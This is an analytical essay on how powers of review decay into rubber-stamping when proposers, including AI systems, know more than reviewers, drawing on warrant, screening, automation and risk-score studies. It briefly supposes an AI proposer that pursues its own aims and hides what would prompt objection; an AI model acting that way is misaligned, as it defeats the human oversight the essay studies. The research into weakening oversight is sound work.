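# How human review becomes a formality when the reviewed know better, and whether the veto survives

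## What it means for a power of review to become a formality

Many institutions split a decision between one party that makes a proposal and another that can approve or block it. Judges review police requests for search warrants, ethics boards review experiments on people, doctors review diagnoses that software suggests, and heads of state sign or refuse bills. This arrangement assumes that the reviewer can recognise a bad proposal. That assumption weakens when the proposer knows more than the reviewer, which is increasingly common now that the proposer often uses software or is software. The same doubt applies to a proposal for the far future, which would give people who deliberate without AI a veto over conclusions about humanity's long-run course that others had reached with AI's help.

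In the US state of Utah, police officers apply for search warrants through an electronic system. A judge opens the officer's sworn statement, the affidavit, and approves or denies the request. One officer wanted to search a phone, apparently for evidence of drug offences, and entered "a rose gold iPhone" in the field for the premises to be searched, which should have identified a place or a person. The judge approved the request in 39 seconds, apparently without changing the officer's entries, so the warrant named nobody. Read literally, it let the police seize anyone's rose gold iPhone for as long as it stayed in force. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, the largest quantitative study of warrants to date, found it in a random sample of 40 warrants approved within a minute. They think the mistake probably did no harm, but it raises the question, for every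 other approval, of whether the judge would have stopped a bad request.

The *reviewer* is whoever may approve or block a proposal, here the judge. The *proposer* is the person, organisation or machine that makes the proposal. A *veto* is a formal power to stop a proposal from taking effect. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide, whether or not anyone uses it, while *real authority* is effective control over what gets decided. Economists have modelled the gap between the two. The Utah judge had formal authority over the iPhone request, but the officer's wording went through unchanged, so the officer had the real authority.

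*Rubber-stamping* means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. The outcome alone does not show whether a reviewer is doing this. A judge who approves everything after reading it closely is not rubber-stamping, but a clerk who reads nothing is, even if he sends back every hundredth form. Two figures describe how a reviewer uses the power. The *override rate* is the share of proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes. *Override accuracy* is the share of those overrides that turn out better than the proposal they replaced.

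### Why a high approval rate proves little

The Utah study covered 33,465 applications over nearly three years. Excluding those that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% in the end, with a median review time of three minutes. When de Figueiredo and colleagues showed early results to lawyers, police officers and judges, some saw proof of a broken system and others saw a system working exactly as it should. The researchers could not tell which view was right because they had no measure of how good the applications were. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) raises the same difficulty about people who check the output of AI systems, since approving nearly everything unchanged could mean that the model is strong or that the review is ceremonial.

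A high approval rate can also mean that proposers take the reviewer very seriously. In *Man and His Government* (1963), the political theorist Carl Friedrich described what he called the rule of anticipated reactions, which is that people subject to someone's power shape their conduct around the response they expect. An officer who knows that a judge will refuse a request does not send it, so the veto works without the judge having to use it.

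A small invented example makes the problem plain. Three permit offices each receive 1,000 applications a year and approve 990.

In the careless office, 100 of the applications are bad. The reviewer reads none of them and sends back ten for missing signatures, which have nothing to do with merit. On average one of those ten is bad, so 99 bad applications go through. In the lucky office, only ten applications are bad, and the reviewer catches them all. In the feared office, applicants prepare 1,090 applications, 100 of them bad, but drop 90 of the bad ones because they expect a refusal. They file the other 1,000, and the reviewer catches the ten remaining bad ones.

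| Office | Approval rate | Override accuracy | Bad permits issued | Bad permits issued if review ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 99% | 10% | 99 | 100 |
| Lucky | 99% | 100% | 0 | 10 |
| Feared | 99% | 100% | 0 | 100 |

Ending review would add one bad permit in the careless office, ten in the lucky one and a hundred in the feared one, even though all three have the same approval rate. The lucky and feared offices also have identical files, because the feared office's 90 abandoned drafts never reached the reviewer.

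The United States had a veto that worked partly in this way for nearly fifty years. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, certain states and counties with a record of racial discrimination needed federal approval, known as preclearance, before they changed any voting rule. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), cited the record Congress had when it renewed the law in 2006. Since 1982, the Justice Department's objections had blocked more than 700 changes, and states and localities had altered or withdrawn more than 800 others without a formal objection, for instance after the Department asked for more information. Counting only the objections would miss more than half of the changes that review affected, and even the combined total leaves out changes that officials never submitted.

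Ginsburg called the resulting position a catch-22. If the veto works, opponents can argue that it is unnecessary because little discrimination remains, and if it fails, plenty of discrimination remains but there is little reason to keep a failed remedy. The Supreme Court's majority in *Shelby County* concluded from improved turnout and registration figures that conditions had changed, while granting that the Act had caused much of the improvement. Ginsburg compared dropping preclearance on these grounds to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". The Court struck down the formula that selected the places under review, which left preclearance with almost nowhere to apply.

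Her argument is good only where there is a record like the 800 altered or withdrawn changes, because without one any idle reviewer can claim to be deterring bad proposals that nobody sees.

### Measurements that separate the explanations

The most direct check is a *seeded test*, in which someone adds a proposal known to be bad to those under review and records whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test for an AI coding agent whose users approve 97% of its permission requests. Each of 1,053 paid testers was shown one planted dangerous command, and 143 stopped it. In the invented example, a seeded test would expose the careless office at once.

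People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, so a test that plants many faults makes reviewers look sharper than they are. Results also depend on the kind of fault. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts with several kinds of planted error. It caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, which left a telltale duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

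An institution that attributes its approvals to the quality of its proposals can also check that explanation by having someone independent audit a sample. If a share *q* of the proposals is bad, the chance that *n* independent audits all come back clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is roughly 3/*q*. Showing that fewer than one proposal in a hundred is bad therefore takes about 300 clean audits. *Counting the Bandages* had 140 clean briefs, enough to put the error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, but it treats even that bound as generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of material. De Figueiredo and colleagues did a more limited check of this kind by reading 231 randomly chosen approved warrants. Most seemed justified, as they had expected, but several rested on very thin grounds. In one case, a judge let officers take DNA from two people because of a stolen gun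 under a car seat, though the affidavit didn't connect the gun to a need for DNA.

Override accuracy matters because a high override rate is no better evidence of careful review than a low one. A reviewer who refuses a third of all proposals at random looks vigilant but adds nothing. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about corrections to AI output and recommends that auditors read individual cases alongside the counts. In practice, a refusal often prevents anyone from getting the evidence needed to judge it, as when a reviewer refuses a search and nobody learns what it would have found.

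Time spent per case is easier to record. Utah judges approved about one warrant in ten within a minute, though the affidavits behind those approvals were roughly as long as the rest. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, the median affidavit in this fast group was 1,008 words long and the median review took 43 seconds, which would mean reading about 1,400 words a minute. Reading only the facts of the case, a median of 438 words, would still mean a pace of around 600 words a minute, more than twice what most adults manage. Timing can therefore show that a document wasn't read properly, but it is much worse at showing that it was judged well. A short review may reflect skill. Judges who had once been criminal defence lawyers took over two minutes less than their colleagues, after allowing for other differences, and one explanation de Figueiredo and colleagues offer is that these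 judges already knew where warrants usually go wrong.

A reviewer may also demand changes before approving, which the final approval rate doesn't show. In Utah that rate was 98%, but about a tenth of applications failed at the first attempt, because the judge denied them or the officer withdrew them. Some seven in ten of those later passed. One application was submitted seventeen times. The value of these early rejections and withdrawals depends on what changed between versions, since an officer may have added missing facts or may simply have kept trying.

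None of these measurements distinguishes the lucky office from the feared one, which requires seeing what proposers do when review ends or softens. Institutions rarely arrange this on purpose, but the Utah interviews provide some evidence. Several officers said they knew which judges to avoid, and recalled holding an application back until a more favourable judge came on shift. Strict judges evidently constrained these officers, but the officers had also found a way round them. Within a single district, approval rates ranged from nearly 100% for some judges to below 80% for others. Uniformly good applications could not produce that spread, although the officers' choice of judge complicates the comparison.

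Few institutions seem to collect much of this. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found no shared metrics. Human oversight came up often, but usually without any statement of who reviews, what evidence they use, or what authority they have to overrule.

### How a reviewer loses real authority

If the measurements do point to rubber-stamping, the cause still matters because the remedy depends on it. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to exercise independent judgment. Those shortages lead to three kinds of loss.

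Some reviewers examine a proposal and still cannot tell whether it is good, because they lack the knowledge or see only what the proposer chose to include. A judge considering a warrant, for example, hears only from the police. Extra time does little for these reviewers, who need another source of information.

Other reviewers are able to judge but no longer try. They may be tired or overworked, or they may trust a proposer who is nearly always right. *Counting the Bandages* isolated the effect of trust. When the experimenters told the AI reviewer that the drafter erred 3% of the time, though the true rate was 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review. The false rate made the reviewer check less, but did not make it more willing to accept a draft after a given amount of checking. Because the prompt spelled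 out the downsides of checking, the result is better evidence about the logic of over-trust than about human psychology. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for a related tendency in people to follow a machine's output when other available evidence indicates that it is wrong.

The remaining possibility is that the reviewer sees the fault but is afraid to refuse. De Figueiredo and colleagues list pressures on judges that could have this effect, including elections and the need to keep working with the same police officers. Training would not help such a reviewer, who already knows the right answer and needs protection from the consequences of giving it.

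A seeded test cannot show whether a reviewer lacks effort, lacks ability or is afraid to object, because the planted proposal gets through in every case. A log of what the reviewer opened and a private verdict written before the official one could help distinguish these causes. If the reviewer opened nothing, they made no effort. If they studied the file and privately reached the wrong verdict, they lacked the ability to judge it. If their private verdict was correct but they still approved the proposal, that suggests fear.

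A reviewer can lose real authority and still hold the formal power to refuse. Utah's judges approve most warrants quickly, but they may still deny any of them. The reverse happened with preclearance, which on Ginsburg's account lost its legal footing while it was still stopping discriminatory changes. A *dormant veto*, one that remains in law but has long gone unused, could be an empty power or one that proposers still take care not to provoke. Each case of review therefore requires asking both whether real authority has passed from the reviewer to the proposer and whether the reviewer still holds the formal power to refuse.

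## Why better proposals weaken the reviewer

As a proposer improves, a reviewer gains less by checking or refusing its proposals. A reviewer who knows less than the proposer will usually be wrong when they disagree, and has less reason to investigate. Faults also become rarer, so reviewers miss them more easily and lose the skill of spotting them through lack of practice. Some of these changes are sensible responses to a good proposer, but others are failures.

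### When the reviewer ought to give way

Suppose a proposer is right 99% of the time, so 990 of its 1,000 proposals are good. The reviewer is 90% accurate on good and bad proposals alike, so her mistakes are independent of the proposer's. She objects to nine of the ten bad proposals, but also to 99 of the good ones. Only nine of her 108 objections, or 8.3%, are correct.

If she blocks everything she objects to, she stops nine bad proposals and loses 99 good ones. Her veto therefore pays only if passing a bad proposal costs more than 11 times as much as blocking a good one. Against a proposer that is right 99.9% of the time, the figure is 111. For a proposer that is right with probability *a* and a reviewer who is right with probability *r*, the break-even ratio is

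*a*/(1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*

which grows without limit as *a* approaches 1, unless the reviewer improves too.

A veto can still be justified when the ratio is high. A command that erases a company's records may do thousands of times as much harm as a short delay, and a refusal does little harm if it only sends the proposal back for a second look.

The reviewer may also know things that the proposer doesn't. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a driver who handles unusual roadworks better than the software and a hiring manager who sees more of an applicant than the CV shows. Suppose that such knowledge leads the reviewer to object to five of the ten bad proposals and only one of the 990 good ones. If she objects only on that basis, she is right five times out of six, and her veto improves decisions even if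 both kinds of mistake do equal harm. Her general opinion of the other proposals is still worth very little.

The reviewer's objections are even less reliable if she tends to make the same errors as the proposer. She may have learned from the same sources, or may read each case in the proposer's own summary. Suppose she is still right 90% of the time overall but misses half of the bad proposals. Her 100 mistakes then consist of approving five bad proposals and objecting to 95 good ones. She also objects to the other five bad proposals, so only five of her 100 objections are correct, and the break-even ratio rises from 11 to 19. If she errs whenever the proposer does, none of her objections is correct.

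Catching every bad proposal helps a reviewer very little. If she does so but still makes 100 mistakes, all of them are objections to good proposals, and the ratio of false to correct objections falls only from 11 to 10. Her problem is the number of false objections, so she gains more from learning when not to object than from learning to spot more faults.

This argument holds only while the proposer and the reviewer want the same thing. If a proposer foresees every consequence perfectly but uses one proposal in five to benefit itself at the reviewer's expense, 200 of the 1,000 proposals are bad from her point of view. With 90% accuracy, she objects to 180 of those and to 80 good ones, so 69% of her objections are correct. Her veto then does more good than harm, even if blocking a good proposal is twice as harmful as passing a bad one. But a proposer with other aims also has a motive to hide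 whatever would make her object, which would lower her accuracy on the self-serving proposals.

### How much a reviewer will bother to find out

The reviewer in these examples has a fixed accuracy, but a real reviewer chooses how much to investigate. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled that choice in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Their principal holds formal authority and can overrule an agent who looks for projects on her behalf. The candidate projects all look alike at first, and some are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal's effort gives her a probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent's effort gives the agent a probability *e* of learning the same. Her favourite project would bring her a profit of *B*. The agent's favourite would bring her α*B* on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely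 their interests align.

An informed principal picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because she expects some profit from it and cannot find anything better herself. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of her effort, her payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

Raising *E* a little makes her likelier to get *B*, but it also means giving up the *e*α*B* she could have expected by relying on the agent. She stops where the difference equals the marginal cost of effort, *g*′(*E*):

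(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)

She investigates less when the agent is informed more often and when his interests are closer to hers. If her effort costs *BE*²/2, its marginal cost is *BE* and the condition becomes *E* = 1 − α*e*. If α is 0.9, she is informed with probability 0.55 when the agent is informed half the time, but only 0.145 when he is informed 95% of the time. The share of his proposals that she accepts without having learned anything herself rises from 45% to 85.5%. Although she has less control, her payoff rises from 0.60*B* to 0.87*B*.

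An outsider could hardly detect the change from the reviewer's approval rate. In a special case of the model, α is the chance that both parties prefer the same project. In that case, she overrules 5.5% of the weaker agent's proposals and about 1.5% of the better agent's, so her approval rate rises only from 94.5% to about 98.5%.

The principal may still prefer to keep formal authority. It changes the outcome only when both parties are informed and prefer different projects, so for given levels of effort it is worth *Ee*(1 − α)*B* to her, or about 0.014*B* with the better agent. The drawback is that it weakens the agent's initiative. An informed principal ignores his findings, so his reward for investigating is proportional to 1 − *E*. Giving him the final say would increase that reward and make him work harder. But a principal who seldom investigates discourages him very little. At *E* =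 0.145 he keeps 85.5% of the reward he would have if she never investigated, compared with 45% at *E* = 0.55. She can therefore keep formal authority over a very good agent with little loss of his initiative, which may help explain why little-used vetoes survive.

Formal authority also insures the principal against an agent who, with full control, might occasionally impose something very bad on her. She can use it even when she is uninformed. Suppose one of the projects would harm her, and the agent can produce evidence that she is able to check. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can refuse to approve anything until he rules that project out. She only needs to recognise proof that the fault is absent, without having to find the fault herself.

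The loss of initiative depends on the kind of work under review. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent has to discover something, and he stops trying if his discoveries won't count. They contrast this with tax evasion or embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) models a case in which checking encourages discovery. The agent comes up with an idea and the principal investigates its value. If their interests are close enough, she mostly rejects ideas that would have hurt them both, so he has more reason to look for good ones. The paper's example is Steve Jobs, who once asked Apple's designers for 50 versions of a cardboard box. Many of them found his interventions motivating.

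### When proposals outnumber the hours

Aghion and Tirole's principal investigates even less if she supervises many agents. If the cost of effort in the example above depends on her total effort across all her agents, supervising ten of the better sort would leave her informed about each one's project only 1.45% of the time. She also investigates less when a decision is urgent. If delay reduces profit and the opportunity is short-lived, she makes only a cursory check, or none if the agent's interests are close enough to hers. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is good for a firm, because agents can believe a boss's promise not to interfere when she has no time to do so.

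Software that helps people write proposals can overload a reviewer who never agreed to it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewers' total time. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, some submissions go unread or all of them are read less closely. Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, offers some evidence of the result. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI.

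If the workload grows 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years, and a one-time 95% cut in the workload postpones it by 11.4 years. Naito concludes that institutions must limit how fast submissions grow, for instance by capping the number per person. He offers the inequality as a hypothesis without calibrating it to data, and the argument applies only where anyone may submit. A hospital with a steady number of patients, for example, can keep up by hiring staff.

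### Why rare faults slip past

Even reviewers with plenty of time tend to miss rare things, a tendency psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that Wolfe's participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Researchers have since found the effect in searches for driving hazards, skin lesions and tumours, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

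Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these people had seen the target and pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%. Much of the effect in this experiment therefore came from haste. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste could explain missed tumours, because a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

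Radiologists, too, miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary screening. They also knew that the session was part of a study, but Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, because no patient's health was at stake.

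Detection seems to get worse still as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searching for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the study behind these figures, found that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. Judging a legal argument is not much like scanning a picture, so these numbers should not be applied to it directly. Programmers who tire of approving one command after another from an AI agent are a closer match.

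Part of the effect is reasonable. Someone who knows that faults are rare ought to demand stronger evidence before reporting one, just as the reviewer with 90% accuracy ought to distrust her objections. Evans and colleagues think this response probably serves people well in most situations. In cancer screening, however, missing a tumour does far more harm than calling a healthy woman back, so a habit that reduces false alarms by missing more tumours does damage. Another part of the effect comes from people pressing the wrong key after seeing the target, which benefits nobody.

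Simple remedies have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the low-prevalence effect didn't shrink when researchers showed searchers which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at, split each picture in half, or made people wait before answering. Filming people improved their detection overall but didn't narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Results for having two people search were mixed.

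Becker and colleagues had more success with a version of the seeded test. They mixed 50 extra pictures, all containing a target, into 250 ordinary ones and pointed out the target after each answer. Detection in the ordinary pictures improved. But when people had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit depended on how often the extra pictures contained that letter. Planted faults may therefore help a reviewer detect only faults of the same sort, and so offer little protection against a new one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

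### Why vigilance becomes expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to keep reviewers alert rises sharply as the AI under review becomes more reliable. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats this result as a special case of a more general one.

In a simple model, an AI errs with probability *p*, and a reviewer chooses the share *v* of its errors that she will catch, at a cost to her of *v*²/2 dollars per task. She earns a bonus *R* for each correct final answer. Her marginal benefit from catching more errors is *Rp*, because her vigilance matters only when the AI errs, and her marginal cost is *v*, so she chooses *v* = *Rp*. To get her to catch half of the errors, the employer must pay *R* = 0.5/*p*. That is $5 per correct answer if the AI errs 10% of the time,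 $50 at 1% and $500 at 0.1%, although her effort costs her only 12.5 cents per task in each case.

Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit under any scheme that rewards accuracy alone, including spot checks and bonuses for a good overall record. For the more elaborate schemes, they show only that it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*, which is slow. Their proof assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. An employer who could fine reviewers for missed errors would avoid the enormous wage bill, but in the simple case the fine would have to be $500 at an error rate of 0.1%. Some professionals face penalties that large for negligence, but most people who check routine output do not.

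Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying the reviewer only for catching those. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and catching one earns $10, the reviewer again chooses to catch half of all errors, at an average cost to the employer of 25 cents a task. That cost stays the same however good the AI is, provided the reviewer can't tell planted errors from real ones and somebody knows the right answer. Old mistakes that people have since corrected can meet both conditions, but there will be fewer of them as the AI improves.

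In these models, even a diligent and clear-headed reviewer has less reason to check a better AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. Her gain from checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so if errors fall from 10% to 1%, a given check is worth a tenth as much but takes just as long. Small differences can also switch her from one way of working to another, because if she is better off handing over some of the tasks, she is better off handing over all of them. An institution might therefore see careful checking one month and hardly any the next, with no gradual decline in between. The worker's choice is best for her, but it can harm an employer that loses more from an error than she does.

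Some employers might do better with a worse AI. Athey and colleagues adapt Aghion and Tirole's model so that an AI does the principal's investigating while a human employee still looks for projects. The employee's effort falls as the AI improves, and falls further if the AI makes the final decision. In their worked example with α set to 0.9, an organisation earns 0.725*B* if its AI decides and finds the best project half the time, compared with 0.9*B* if it has no AI. The AI must find the best project about 89% of the time before it is worth having. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, likewise mentions choosing a less reliable AI as one rational response. It also recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know what to check.

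Similar evidence comes from an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poor AI or none, according to an account by Ethan Mollick quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024).

### How skill fades without use

The remaining mechanism works over years. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described chemical plants and similar works where computers had taken over routine control and people stood by in case something went wrong. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that these skills decay without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. He will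 have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal.

Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process, but someone called in during an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant could rely on their experience of running it by hand, while their successors would never get that experience.

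Bainbridge thought that watching for faults was beyond human ability, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper difficulty is that the operator has to decide which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if a company installs a computer when human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding.

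She based her paper on engineering practice and earlier studies rather than an experiment of her own, but researchers have since measured a loss of skill among doctors who work with AI. Losing skill also strengthens the case for deference. If lack of practice lowers the reviewer's accuracy from 90% to 80%, the break-even ratio against a proposer that is right 99% of the time rises from 11 to almost 25. The reviewer then has good reason to overrule even less often, which further reduces her practice.

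### Which of these changes need a remedy

A reviewer is right to defer to a proposer who shares her aims and is better informed. Urging her to be tougher would only make her block more good proposals. She becomes more useful if she gets information the proposer lacks, or if the institution limits her veto to the kinds of cases where her objections have proved correct.

Investigating less is also rational, but whether it is harmless depends on who suffers from the mistakes. Aghion and Tirole's principal bears the consequences of her own, so nobody needs to correct how much she checks. The mistakes of a judge, a doctor or an ethics board mostly hurt other people, who may need far more checking than the reviewer would choose to do. Planting errors and rewarding reviewers who catch them can help here, as can penalizing negligence. Neither does much for a reviewer with too many cases, who needs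 fewer of them or more time for each.

Overlooking a visible tumour and forgetting how to run a plant are failures, even if the habits behind them make sense elsewhere. Letting people take back a hasty answer helps with some of the oversights. To keep operators skilled, Bainbridge suggested that they take manual control briefly in every shift, or train on a simulator where that is impractical. She added that simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies. In her view, the systems that least often need human help may need the most spending on training.

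Letting reviewers practise on real cases leads to more mistakes. If a machine errs 1% of the time and a person 10%, having the person decide one case in twenty unaided raises the overall error rate from 1% to 1.45%. An institution that wants a capable reviewer in ten years has to accept those extra mistakes now, and they will become harder to justify to the people who suffer them as the machine improves.

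## Judges and officials with algorithmic risk scores

In the American courts that researchers have studied most closely, judges who use statistical risk scores reject a large share of the software's recommendations, though many of these rejections seem to make decisions worse. There is more reason to suspect rubber-stamping in some government offices, where clerks and police officers rarely change similar scores.

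### What a risk score is and who decides

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Most scores are simple checklists. Statisticians search past cases for facts associated with later misconduct and give each fact points, and the score is the total. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 US counties use, has nine factors, mainly about criminal history.

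A separate rule then turns the score into a recommendation, such as release or detention. The same scores can lead to very different recommendations, depending on the cutoff someone chooses. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a case from Kentucky, where scores ran from 0 to 24. In 2011 the state began recommending release without money bail for everyone scoring below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had previously granted it in only 32% of cases, and a cutoff of 4 would have matched that practice.

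The judge receives the score as one item among several. In Kentucky, a court employee read out the risk level over the phone, along with details of the person and the alleged crime, and the judge decided within a few minutes. Elsewhere the judge gets a written report.

In all of these courts, the judge keeps the formal authority to decide. The leading case on sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a man challenged his sentence because the judge had consulted a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner kept its workings secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must have other reasons for the sentence.

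### How far judges follow the recommendation

An override rate alone doesn't show how much a recommendation influences a judge, because the judge might have made the same decision without it. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, addressed this by randomly choosing which recommendations the judge would see. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) calls it the first real-world field experiment of its kind. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying a deposit. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every case, so they could also count how often the judge's decisions differed from recommendations the judge never saw.

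*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The paper's counts give the following rates.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision differed from it | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Differed when it was cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Differed when it was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
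| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the recommendation lowered disagreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is less than a fifth of the disagreement expected without it. The share of people who got cash bail and the accuracy of the judge's decisions hardly changed. These are interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method ahead of the final analysis.

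In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky's reform using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. One reason releases rose so little may be that some people would have paid money bail and gone home anyway, so waiving it didn't always free anyone.

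From July 2002, Virginia calculated risk scores for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences if its sentencing guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. It aimed to divert the least risky quarter to probation or another lighter punishment. If someone scored low enough, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended such an alternative. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders on either side of the cutoff, who were much alike except for that recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

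The box clearly affected sentencing, yet fewer than half of those recommended for diversion were diverted. Time behind bars shifted from low-scoring to high-scoring eligible offenders, while the total stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Prosecutors share responsibility for these results, since most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, many of which include an agreed sentence.

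Judges in Harris County, Texas, went against the pretrial department's release recommendations even more often, as much as 66% of the time, according to a federal judge's finding that Garrett and Monahan cite in *Judging Risk*. Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and Machine*, a recent review of the field, that risk-scoring tools have so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

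### How a recommendation shifts the blame

A recommendation can influence a judge without telling her anything new. Kentucky is a good place to look for this effect because many judges there already heard the risk level before June 2011, when the state added a recommendation without changing how it calculated risk.

Albright compares two theories. If recommendations only convey information, a judge who already knows the risk level should ignore them. If they also provide cover, she should become more lenient, because she can point to the state's advice when a release goes wrong. Suppose a judge thinks that a defendant will commit misconduct with probability *p* if she releases him without money bail. Let *m* be the damage to her reputation if he does. If she demands money, he stays in jail with probability *q*, at a cost to her of *d*. She demands money when

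*pm* > *qd*

With invented values of *m* = 10, *q* = 0.5 and *d* = 2, she demands money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, so that *m* falls to 5, the threshold rises to 20%. She now releases people whose risk is between 10% and 20%, although her opinion of them hasn't changed.

Albright tested the theories on about 131,000 Kentucky cases by comparing people with low or moderate scores, who gained a recommendation, with high scorers, who did not. Lenient bail became about 50% more common in the first group. Part of that rise could have come from the new law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, though Albright estimates that they were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 30% to 40% among people close to the cutoff.

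A second check covered people facing minor charges who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges could easily see without software that these people were low-risk, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges. It is weaker evidence that blame was the reason, because judges might also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature. Even after a 50% rise from such a low base, judges would still be requiring money in roughly half of the cases where the state advised against it.

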